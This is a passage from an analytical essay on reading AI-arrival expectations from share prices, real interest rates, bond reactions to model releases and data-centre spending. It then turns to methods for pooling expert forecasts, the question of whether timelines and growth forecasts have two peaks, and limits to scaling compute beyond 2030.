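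Suppose a share will be worth H if an AI company succeeds and L if it fails, and investors give success a probability p. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, the price P is the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities:

P = pH + (1 − p)L, so p = (P − L) / (H − L)

An observer sees only the share price. If a share costs 100 and would be worth 340 after success and 40 after failure, the implied probability of success is 60/300, or 20%. If it would be worth only 160 after success, the same price implies a probability of 60/120, or 50%. To work out the probability, the observer must already know what investors think the share would be worth after success.

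Price changes are just as ambiguous. Suppose the share falls 12%, from 100 to 88. Investors who still expect it to be worth 340 after success may have cut the probability of success from 20% to 16%. Or they may still put the probability at 20% but now expect success to be worth 280. Or they may have changed neither estimate and expect everything to happen later. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a delay of about twenty months would take 12% off the price. After the midterms, investors were worried about just such a delay, to data centres.

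Investors also want to be paid for taking risks. If they require an expected return of 10%, the share must be worth 110 on average to sell for 100. The implied probabilities then rise from 20% to 23% in the first case and from 50% to 58% in the second. The adjustment could be much larger for transformative AI. An investor who expects success to make everyone rich will value an extra dollar less after success than after failure. If it is worth half as much, the first share's price of 100 implies a one-in-three chance of success. Prices can also overstate the chance of success, because someone who fears losing a job to AI may buy AI shares as insurance and pay more than their expected value.

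Short investment horizons also make it harder to infer beliefs from prices. A fund manager who plans to sell in six months cares mainly about what the next buyer will pay. If that manager expects AGI in 2035 but doubts that anything will convince other buyers before the sale, the belief may not affect the price.

The economist Basil Halperin thinks markets look further ahead than this suggests. In an interview with the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he estimates that the payments that give shares their value lie ten or twenty years away on average. As a sign of how forward-looking markets are, he cites the reaction to an essay, written as if from June 2028, in which AI destroys white-collar jobs and consumer spending collapses. The essay spread widely in February 2026, and share prices fell, reportedly because of it. Halperin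 doubts that the essay's economics holds together. If he is right on both points, a vivid but flawed story can move prices, which makes them a worse guide to what will happen.

Share prices are least informative about catastrophe. If investors expect AI to kill everyone, no company's shares are worth much, so a high price can reflect only hopes for a good outcome. Some economists have turned to government bonds for evidence about both extremes.

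### From expected upheaval to interest rates

The real interest rate is the rate after subtracting inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that it should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they think it will go well or badly. They first made the case in a forum post and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). The reasoning has four steps:

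1. Most people prefer to spend steadily over time, not to be poor this year and rich the next.
2. If they expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow.
3. With fewer savers and more borrowers, the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend.
4. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save, so the fear of extinction raises the rate in the same way.

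Economists relate the real interest rate, r, to the economy's growth rate, g, with the formula r = ρ + σg. The term ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't be alive to see it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% annual risk of extinction would raise ρ to about 6%, and the real rate to about 8% even if growth stayed at 2%.

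The figure of 31% assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth. A much smaller rise in yields could still mean that they see a serious chance of it. Take a bond that makes one payment in thirty years, and suppose there is a 20% chance that by then AI will have killed everyone or made them so rich that the payment is worth almost nothing to them. Investors should pay about 20% less for the bond, which adds only about 0.8 percentage points to its annual yield over thirty years. If the 20% chance falls within ten years, it adds about 2.3 points to the yield of a ten-year bond, and a 50% chance adds more than seven.

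The American thirty-year real interest rate had ended 2022 at 1.6% when Chow and colleagues wrote their post, which concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines for transformative AI, of up to ten years. Either investors were right and transformative AI was probably decades away, or they were wrong and anyone who knew better could profit. By 31 March 2026 the rate had risen to 2.75%, which was the highest in 20 to 25 years, according to Halperin, but still within the historical range. Halperin said that investors did not seem to share the beliefs about AI common in San Francisco with any strong confidence.

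By the arithmetic above, a rise from 1.6% to 2.75% is about what we would expect if investors went from ignoring such an upheaval to giving it a 29% chance within thirty years, but the rise is not evidence that they did. Halperin attributes most of the rise in rates since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and thinks borrowing to build data centres has probably added to it. On 2 December 2026 the ten-year yield reached 5.08%, which Xinhua linked to jobs data and an expected increase in the Federal Reserve's rate. That yield includes expected inflation, so the real rate was lower. It was far below where it should be if investors widely believed that such an upheaval had a 50% chance of happening within ten years.

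Interest rates are therefore evidence against the view that investors widely and confidently expect an early, drastic transformation, but they can't easily distinguish a 5% chance from a 20% chance over thirty years. They also provide little evidence about whether investors expect milder outcomes. Halperin says growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates. An investor could expect AI to meet several of the AGI definitions in the forecasts without expecting growth much above 5%.

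The historical support for the theory is suggestive at best. Chow and colleagues found that when real rates were higher in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth over the next ten years or more tended to be higher too. But inflation-linked bonds go back only a few decades, and the periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent observations than points on the graph. For extinction, they found essentially no direct evidence and relied on evidence from individual behaviour. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Unlike the prospect of extinction, a disaster that people expect to survive may lead them to save more in preparation.

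### What bonds did when new models came out

If the theory is right, good news about AI should raise interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how yields on ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds changed around major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, with windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each release. The windows start early because outside experts sometimes get a model before the public does.

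Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same calendar years. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, the probability of a result this extreme was about 4% in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one. A second test, which shifted the record of yields forwards and backwards against the release dates, gave weaker evidence, with probabilities of 8% and 15%.

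Next they sorted the releases by whether the median date for general AI on Metaculus had moved earlier or later. It moved earlier around 17 releases, which account for most of the fall in yields. The corrected probability of such a result by chance was 0.7% in the shorter window and 4% in the longer. They found no significant change in yields around the other 13 releases. Leaving out any one release made little difference to the results.

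Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because bonds react to AI releases despite having no direct connection to AI companies. The evidence for a reaction is fairly good, though 30 releases are not many and the windows around them overlap, especially in 2025. The direction of the reaction is puzzling. In the simplest model, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total would be about 1.5 or 2.9 points. It would be odd if investors grew so much more doubtful about transformation each time AI did better than expected, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

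One objection is that the gains may not go to the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds. Caleb Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models an economy in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. Those who set the price of safe bonds may expect to be poorer, so they save more. Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They replied that the rich would still dominate the bond market, and that growth of 30% would have to benefit almost everyone. The first reply is weaker if the rich keep most of their money in shares, and the second may not hold for growth of 11%.

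*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In its model, households that are wealthier when transformative AI arrives control more of the automated labour. Competition to build wealth by then raises interest rates in advance. The two papers show how much the answer depends on who gains and how, which nobody yet knows.

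Other explanations concern the government's debt and the savings of the rich. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this effect in the price of insurance against a US default and found no clear pattern. Wealthy shareholders may also save much of what they gain from an AI boom, and some of that money ends up in bonds. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, the bond manager PIMCO thinks AI may lower real rates over the medium term even if it raises growth later.

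Yields may also depend on the kind of model released. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This is hard to explain if yields only track expected arrival dates, because both kinds of release can be news of progress.

A more basic objection to the formula, made in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings new kinds of goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want to save so that they can afford them. Andrews and Farboodi list models with a growing variety of goods among those in which rates need not rise. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence of long timelines than they seemed in early 2023.

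### Few believers and expensive bets

Even if the basic theory is right, interest rates could be low because few investors have considered transformative AI. Chow and colleagues describe an asset price as roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If people with 2% of the money are sure that AI will transform the world by 2030, and the rest never think about it, the average hardly changes. The planner could correctly conclude from low rates that most investors don't expect early transformation, but not that they are well informed and have considered the question carefully.

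Economists usually answer that a few well-informed traders are enough to correct a price, because they keep betting until it is right. Chow and colleagues estimated that if markets were wrong about AI, traders could easily make $1 trillion in Treasury bonds alone. The obvious bet is to borrow long-term bonds, sell them and buy them back more cheaply once rates have risen. If the real yield on a bond with a single payment in thirty years rises from 2.75% to 3.75%, its price falls by about 25%. But if the yield first drops to 1.75%, the price rises by about a third, and the trader has to put up money to cover the loss. If Andrews and Farboodi are right, such a drop in yields is most likely when AI is doing well.

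The final payoff is also doubtful, because nobody could collect after a catastrophe and the winnings would matter little in a world of abundance. The trader profits only if other investors come to expect transformation while money is still useful. Few funds can wait twenty years for that, because their clients would leave long before then. The wait is less of a problem for very early timelines. Someone who expects unmistakable signs of transformation in 2027 has to survive only a year or two of losses, so if many wealthy investors were confident of that date, some of them should be making the bet.

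### What the spending shows

Companies building data centres are also betting on AI. Ives still expects large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027, even after the elections. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study in which Wachter and Wachter argue that spending on this scale, together with industry forecasts, implies expectations of high economic growth, though with wide uncertainty. This is a reason to think the companies' managers are more optimistic about AI than bond investors are.

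How optimistic investors must be depends on what a data centre would be worth if AI disappoints. Suppose a company spends 100 on one that will be worth 400 if transformative AI arrives early. If it could otherwise use the building for ordinary computing worth 80, the project is expected to make money if the chance of early arrival is above 6.25% (20/320). If the fallback is worth only 40, the chance must be above 16.7% (60/360). A company that fears losing its existing business to a rival may build at even lower odds. Observers can therefore use spending to infer a rough minimum for the probability investors assign to early arrival only if they know the fallback value, and that minimum may be low.

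The managers who approve the spending may also be risking other people's money. On 5 November, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost a record 12.7% of the insured amount per year. CoreWeave's lenders and managers can agree about when AGI will arrive and still disagree about a project, because lenders lose heavily if it fails but get no share of the gains if it succeeds enormously.

Building plans can change for reasons unrelated to AI's prospects. After the midterms, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that every hyperscaler was thinking about building outside the United States. People can also expect a lot of building without expecting AGI soon. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the world's hyperscale data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A few months later, the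 panel's answers implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

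## Combining forecasts and testing for two peaks

A planner who wants a distribution over arrival dates has to build it from published forecasts, because share prices and capital spending don't reveal one. The choice of averaging method hardly matters when forecasters roughly agree, but when they split into two groups, it can determine whether early arrival looks like a serious possibility or a remote one.

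### Three ways to average two forecasts

Two forecasters have weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. As before, F(t) is the probability of arrival by date t, and f(t) is the probability density at that date.

- Averaging probabilities: F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t). For each date, take the average of the probabilities that the forecasters give to arrival by then. The result is a mixture, which statisticians also call a linear pool.
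- Averaging log densities: log f(t) = w₁ log f₁(t) + w₂ log f₂(t) + c, where the constant c makes the total area 1. This amounts to raising each curve to the power of its weight, multiplying the two together and rescaling the result. Statisticians call it a logarithmic pool.
- Averaging quantiles: T(q) = w₁T₁(q) + w₂T₂(q), where T(q) is the date by which a forecaster gives arrival a probability of q. If one forecaster reaches 10% in 2026 and the other in 2041, the combined forecast reaches 10% halfway between, in 2033.

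Suppose the first forecaster's distribution is a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on the start of 2030, and the second's is centred on the start of 2045. Both have a standard deviation of three years, so each forecaster sees about a 68% chance that arrival falls within three years of the centre. (The earlier curve puts some probability on dates that have already passed, which a real forecast wouldn't, but bell curves keep the arithmetic simple.) Equal weights give these results:

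| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log densities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks | 2030 and 2045 | Mid-2037 | Mid-2037 |
| Standard deviation | 8.1 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 80% interval | Mid-2027 to mid-2047 | Late 2033 to early 2041 | Late 2033 to early 2041 |
| Arrival between mid-2034 and mid-2040 | 7% | 68% | 68% |
| Arrival before 2032 | 37% | 3% | 3% |

Each forecaster gives a 7% chance of arrival between mid-2034 and mid-2040. Averaging their log densities or quantiles raises that to 68%, which both forecasters would reject.

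Combining log densities produces this peak because it multiplies the forecasters' densities, which makes the result low at any date that one forecaster almost rules out. In 2030 the second forecaster's density is close to zero, and so is the product. In mid-2037 neither density is high or negligible, so the combined density is about 23 times as high as in 2030.

Averaging log densities and averaging quantiles give the same answer here only because the two forecasters are equally confident. If the second forecaster's standard deviation is nine years instead of three, averaging quantiles still gives a centre of mid-2037, now with a standard deviation of six years. Averaging log densities moves the centre to mid-2031 because it gives more weight to the more confident forecaster. That extra weight improves the forecast only if the confidence is justified.

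### Matching the average to the disagreement

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) argue in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that the right way to average forecasts depends on why they differ. If each forecast describes a different way the world might be, the differences are part of the uncertainty, and a mixture of the forecasts keeps them. If the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same distribution, the differences are errors, and averaging quantiles lets high and low errors cancel.

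Howerton and colleagues tried both methods on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Four models predicted total infections over a year, two assuming that immunity lasts and two that it wears off. If it lasts, there can be at most 1,000 infections. If it wears off, the disease either dies out after infecting 500 to 1,000 people or keeps circulating and causes 1,500 to 2,000 infections. Averaging quantiles produced a forecast that peaked between 1,000 and 1,500, in the gap between those outcomes. The mixture scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

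The result changed when the models predicted the largest number of cases in a single week. That peak comes before immunity has had time to wear off, so the models differed mainly in how fast they assumed the disease spreads. Averaging quantiles scored better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' assumptions.

The dispute over whether present methods can reach AGI resembles the dispute over immunity. One side is right, and few people hold the compromise view that present methods will partly work and deliver AGI in 2037, so a mixture suits this dispute. Forecasters in the same camp may share a model and differ only in estimates such as how fast computing power will grow. Their disagreement is more like the one between models about the rate of spread. A planner can therefore average quantiles within each camp and then mix the camps' forecasts,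 a combination that Howerton and colleagues also consider.

Forecasters are calibrated if things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. A mixture of calibrated forecasts is known to be too spread out. Gneiting and Ranjan proved this, and *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies their proof to forecasts of when something will happen. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that averaging the forecasts' quantiles instead gives the same mean as a mixture and always a lower variance. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the quantile average of calibrated forecasts is closer to calibrated than a mixture but is still not fully calibrated.

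These results assume that the forecasters are calibrated, and experts often aren't. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that the extra width of a mixture can correct for overconfidence. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, checked quantile averages against 49 studies of expert judgment. In 28 of them, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the averages as inaccurate. If the averages had been accurate, the test should have rejected only two or three. Recent forecasts of AI benchmarks also missed by wide margins, so it would be rash to assume that AI forecasters are an exception.

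If forecasters agree on how likely a new piece of evidence was at each possible date, averaging log densities gives the same answer whether they update their forecasts before or after combining them. *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a proof that no other pooling method has this property. With a mixture, the evidence should also change the weights, since it will have fitted one forecaster's view better than the other's. *LLM-Prior* also cites a proof that averaging log densities always gives a single peak when the inputs belong to a family of curves that includes the normal. This makes it a poor starting point for a planner who wants to know whether two peaks exist.

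The deeper disagreement is over how to treat very low probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts it as a merit of logarithmic pooling that it takes experts seriously when they call something very unlikely. That makes sense if the expert knows something that rules the outcome out. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the log odds gives about 3.2%, and averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. The post prefers 5.5%, which is the overall chance of the event if each expert is equally likely to be right. The low probabilities in the tail of an AI timeline seldom reflect specific knowledge. A forecaster who favours 2045 may have drawn a thin early tail without thinking much about 2030, and averaging log densities would let that tail sharply lower the combined probability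 of 2030, even if other forecasters thought that date likely.

Philosophers are more critical of mixtures. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, by Dietrich and List, concludes that linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of people's probabilities, can be a fair procedure but isn't the best way to use what people know. Suppose two people start from even odds, study entirely separate evidence, and each conclude that AGI by 2035 is 70% likely. Any average of their answers is 70%. But both sets of evidence favor AGI by 2035, and multiplying the odds (7/3 × 7/3) gives about 84%. Multiplying makes sense when the evidence is separate, but AI forecasters mostly study the same benchmarks, so multiplying their odds would count the same evidence many times.

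A planner can also keep a set of probabilities instead of choosing a single number, as some of the pooling methods in Elkin and Pettigrew's survey do. In the example, the chance of arrival before 2032 would then be anywhere from almost 0 to 75%. That range reflects the disagreement between the forecasts, but it is too wide for many plans.

Howerton and colleagues point out that a planner who wrongly uses a mixture will overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and may take drastic action, while one who wrongly averages quantiles will be unprepared for them. They advise trying several methods and checking whether the decision changes. For forecasts from rival camps, a mixture is the better starting point.

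### Ord's argument for a broad distribution

Toby Ord's case for broad timelines, in the Forethought essay, is an argument about what disagreement should do to a person's own forecast. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligent, well-informed people still disagree widely about AI timelines, even though they have all moved their dates in response to new evidence.
2. When equally capable people disagree, each of them turns out to see more clearly than the other about half the time.
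3. These people also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is in a good position to judge.
4. So hardly anyone is entitled to give the others almost no chance of being right.
5. A distribution that gives each of them a real chance has to cover all the dates they think likely, so it must be broad.

Ord adds that many of these experts' individual forecasts are also broad distributions. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide. Ord thinks a mixture of the forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil is a reasonable rough guide.

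The step from the fourth point to the fifth depends on the averaging method. In the example of 2030 and 2045, the mixture's 80% interval is about twenty years wide, while the interval from averaging quantiles is less than eight. Someone who treats the experts' differences as noise could respect every expert and still get a narrow forecast. Ord's conclusion holds only if the experts disagree about which of several views is right. That is plausible for AI, since the experts dispute basic questions such as whether present methods are enough.

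One objection is that the experts share sources. If many of them rely on the same METR estimate, or on each other, there may be very few independent opinions among them. Suppose eight of ten forecasters hold the 2030 curve and two hold the 2045 curve. Weighting each forecaster equally gives a 60% chance of arrival before 2032. If the eight all rely on one source and the two on another, weighting each source equally gives 37%. Combining forecasts can also count the same opinion twice when forecasters have already deferred to each other. In a reply to the Forethought essay, one forecaster found it hard to separate deference from personal judgement, since that judgement came from talking to many people.

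This objection changes the weights but supports using a broad distribution, because people who share sources can all be wrong together. *Forecast combinations* reports that a mixture of overconfident forecasts can stay overconfident if the forecasts are too similar. A planner with such forecasts should use a distribution broader than the mixture.

Incentives are harder to deal with. Company leaders and campaigners may gain from forecasting early dates, while academics who built a reputation on scepticism gain from late ones. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* warns that equal weights let malicious or uninformed forecasters distort a mixture. One defence is trimming, which leaves out the most extreme probabilities at each date before averaging the rest. Trimming works well against a lone outlier but poorly when a whole camp holds the extreme view, and it can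 remove an honest early forecast along with a dishonest one. It seems better to give less weight to forecasters who have a clear interest in the result and don't show their reasoning.

The third objection is that the experts aren't all peers. Ord's "half the time" applies only to equals, and the *Survey* cites work by Winkler and Clemen in which averaging only the best performers reduced errors. Some forecasters have done better than others on nearer-term questions, and people inside the leading companies have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. These are good reasons to weight the forecasts unequally, but the weights would have to be very unequal to defeat the argument. If a planner trusts the 2045 forecaster three times as much as the 2030 forecaster, the mixture still gives a 19% chance of arrival before 2032. To lower that chance to 3%, the planner would have to be more than 95% sure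 that the 2030 forecaster is wrong. Few people could justify that much confidence, and in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists dismissing dissenting experts as a common mistake.

A modest version of Ord's argument therefore still holds. Anyone with a narrow distribution needs a specific reason to discount the people who disagree. Their bias or poor record may sometimes be such a reason. The argument doesn't settle how broad the distribution should be or what shape it should have. The mixture of 2030 and 2045, for example, is broad and has two peaks.

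### When two camps produce two peaks

Combining two groups with different averages does not always produce two peaks. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) found that statistics textbooks used to wrongly assume it did for the heights of men and women. In American survey data on people in their twenties, men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of just under three inches. Combining the two bell curves in equal numbers gives a single peak.

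For an equal mixture of two normal curves with the same standard deviation, σ, there are two peaks only if the means are more than 2σ apart. Schilling and colleagues give a short proof:

1. A normal curve bends downwards, like the top of a hill, within one standard deviation of its mean. Further out it bends upwards, like the side of a valley.
2. The mixture is symmetrical, so it is flat at the midpoint between the two means. That point must be either a peak or a dip.
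3. If the means are more than 2σ apart, the midpoint is more than one standard deviation from each. Both curves bend upwards there, so the midpoint is a dip with a peak on either side.
4. If the means are less than 2σ apart, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, and the mixture has its only peak there.

The forecasts centred on 2030 and 2045 easily pass this test, since their means are 15 years apart and 2σ is only 6 years. But if the centres were 2032 and 2045, and each forecast had a standard deviation of 8 years, the mixture would have a single peak in the middle of 2038, because the centres would be 13 years apart and two peaks would require a gap of more than 16. A standard deviation of 8 years isn't unusually large, since it gives an 80% interval about twenty years wide, narrower than those Kokotajlo and Ord published in early 2026.

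Unequal weights make two peaks harder to produce. If one camp has 70% of the weight and the other 30%, the means must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart, or nearly 22 years in this case. A second peak can also be too slight to matter. In an equally weighted mixture with means three standard deviations apart, the dip is only 36% below the peaks. How much probability lies in the gap matters more to a planner than whether a second peak exists.

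Real timelines have long right tails, so they are closer to a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of waiting time than to one on the calendar. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the wait takes up the same distance. Suppose one forecaster's median is 4 years away and another's is 18. Each gives an 80% chance that the wait will be between 0.28 and 3.6 times their median, a slightly narrower range than in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast. An equal mixture of the two forecasts has one peak, less than two years away, and then declines steadily. The later forecaster's probability is spread over so many years that it thickens the tail without creating a second peak.

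With forecasts this broad, the later median would have to be nearly fifty times as far away as the earlier one before a second peak appeared. If each forecaster were confident that the wait would be between about half and about twice the median, 4.6 times would be enough, so whether two peaks appear depends on how confident the forecasters are as well as how far apart their medians are.

Most of the published forecasts are not that confident. The curves from Ord, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all have one peak and a long right tail, and Ord thinks everyone's distribution should have roughly this shape. The combined forecast of Metaculus users has it too, though it might have had two peaks if large groups of users had confidently disagreed.

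Most of these curves date from early 2026 or before, and the November update by Lifland and colleagues could change the number of peaks. If they now expect AI better than the top experts around 2027 and have also given up most of their long tails, a mixture of their forecasts with the LEAP panel's would have a sharp early peak and a low second one a decade or more later. If they have kept their long tails, the mixture would still have one peak. Anyone who claims that timelines have split should therefore show whole distributions, because two medians can be far apart even when the mixture has only one peak.

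### Do growth forecasts have two peaks?

Forecasts of AI's consequences might have two peaks even if forecasts of its arrival date have one. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it.

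Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and works as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast the American economy both overall and under each scenario. They gave a best guess for growth in each forecast, and also gave 10th and 90th percentiles in the overall and rapid forecasts.

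To find out how much depends on the scenario, Karger and colleagues used the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. It divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' means

If AI progress decided which of two separate paths the economy would take, most of the variance would lie between the scenarios. They illustrate this with two invented forecasters of growth in 2030, combining the slow and moderate scenarios into one:

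| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Mean growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 points |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 points |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 points |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 points |

The two forecasters together give rapid progress a 25% chance. Mean growth is 7.6% in the rapid scenario and 2.24% in the slow or moderate scenario. The rapid figure is closer to A's than to B's because A thinks rapid progress is more likely than B does. The variance between scenarios is 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)², or about 5.39. The average variance within scenarios is 0.66, so differences between scenarios account for 89% of the total. A graph of this mixture has two clear peaks.

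The real forecasts look nothing like this. Each part of the variance divides again, into each forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters:

| Source of variance in 2030 growth | Invented example | Economists and AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Between scenarios, each forecaster's own uncertainty | 78% | 5.1% |
| Between scenarios, disagreement between forecasters | 11% | 0.4% |
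| Within scenarios, each forecaster's own uncertainty | 7.8% | 79.1% |
| Within scenarios, disagreement between forecasters | 3.1% | 15.5% |

Differences between scenarios account for only about 5% of the variance in forecasts across all the experts. The share is similar for growth in 2050, and is at most 7% for every group and outcome that Karger and colleagues analysed this way.

This is mainly because the experts expected growth to differ little between scenarios, not because they thought rapid progress unlikely. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, which would add a great deal of variance if they expected it to produce a very different economy. But the median economist expected annual growth of only 3.3% in the rapid scenario, against 2.5% overall. The published figures imply that economists' mean growth forecast was only about one percentage point higher in the rapid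 scenario than in the slow or moderate one. The standard deviations were about 2.0 and 1.4 points, so the gap is far too small to produce two peaks.

If the economists had instead expected 10% growth after rapid progress, with everything else the same, differences between scenarios would have made up about three-quarters of the variance. If they had kept the one-point gap and raised the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 40%, the share would have risen only to about 8%. In February 2026, LEAP ran a shorter version of the survey, whose respondents gave rapid progress a higher chance but made much the same growth forecasts. News that AI is advancing faster than expected will therefore not split these forecasts unless economists also change their minds about capable AI's effect on growth.

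Most of the disagreement was about that effect too. Among economists, different views of growth within a scenario accounted for 16% of the variance, and different views of which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%. The survey is evidence against Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about the economic effects of AI mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Part of the difference may still be about capability, because two people can both assume rapid progress but imagine AI with different capabilities.

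The survey's design makes a split harder to detect. Karger and colleagues chose the scenarios, and their method can detect only splits between them. If respondents were like the imaginary panel C, unsure whether a bottleneck would hold back growth after AI arrived, both outcomes would fall within the rapid scenario, and the method would count the gap between them as variance within a scenario. The growth figure is also an average over the five years to 2030, which would understate a boom that began in 2029. That objection applies less to the results for 2050.

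The fitted curves are a more serious limitation because they can't show two peaks. Karger and colleagues fitted a normal distribution, which has only one peak, to each respondent's three percentiles for growth. If a respondent expected either 3% or 15% growth, with little chance of anything between, the fitted curve would show a single wide peak around the middle. The researchers also capped growth at 10% to stop outliers from dominating the variance, although some experts had forecast much more. An extremely fast scenario would therefore show less growth than the people who believe in it expect.

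Karger and colleagues also had to drop some inconsistent responses. A respondent's overall forecast should be a mixture of their forecasts for each scenario. When someone gave rapid progress a high probability and expected very different growth under it, but also gave a narrow overall forecast, the arithmetic implied a negative variance for the slow or moderate scenario. For growth in 2030, the share dropped was 7% of economists and 22% of AI experts according to an appendix table, although the main text gives a range of 11–21% for economists across all the questions. The dropped responses probably came disproportionately from people who expected very different outcomes across the scenarios.

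Even so, these flaws are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 5% and 89%. Before any curve-fitting, economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0% after slow AI progress, 2.6% after moderate and 3.3% after rapid. Most of these experts don't expect the American economy to take one of two sharply different paths depending on how capable AI becomes by 2030. They may be wrong, and Karger and colleagues suspect that showing respondents the historical growth figures may have kept their forecasts too close to the past. The survey also doesn't rule out that a small group is right to expect extreme growth.

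The survey's main outcomes were growth, productivity, labour force participation and the distribution of wealth. None measures the returns to people who invested in AI. Those returns can have two peaks even if growth has one, because a company with large debts may either meet its payments and keep the profits or default and leave its shareholders with nothing.

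## Writing down the branches, including a market correction

Most forecasts of AI timelines and economic growth have a single peak, but outcomes could still diverge sharply for two reasons. Developers may be unable to keep multiplying their computing power and staff beyond about 2030, in which case AGI either comes before then or takes much longer. AI companies also have large debts, which they will either repay or default on. A planner should estimate how strong each effect is before dividing the future into branches.

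### AGI by 2030, or slower progress

Todd, in *The Case for AGI by 2030*, argued in 2025 that AI has advanced mainly because developers keep multiplying their computing power and the number of people working on better algorithms. Neither can keep growing this fast much beyond 2030, because several limits apply at about the same time:

- Companies were already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres that could train the leading model of 2028. A tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, and a further step would cost trillions.
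- AI chips were on course to use about 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need about 40%.
- TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could produce about five times as many by using factory capacity that now serves mobile phones. Fifty times as many would take a huge programme of factory building.
- OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. If the research workforce has to double every one to three years, the supply of talented people will run out.

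Todd expected progress to slow between about 2028 and 2032 unless AI could by then pay for its own growth and do much of the research. Todd gave these two outcomes roughly even odds, though the estimate for the early arrival of AI that can contribute meaningfully to AI research varied between 30% and 80% "depending on the day". Such AI may come before AI that can do almost all remote work.

Newer figures support the claim that present growth can't last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Everything that supports this growth is growing more slowly:

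| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train leading language models | 5 times | Since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 4 times | 2024 and 2025 |
| The world's stock of AI computing power | 3 times | 2025 |
| New AI computing capacity added each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Capital spending by five hyperscalers | 1.7 times | Mid-2023 to early 2026 |
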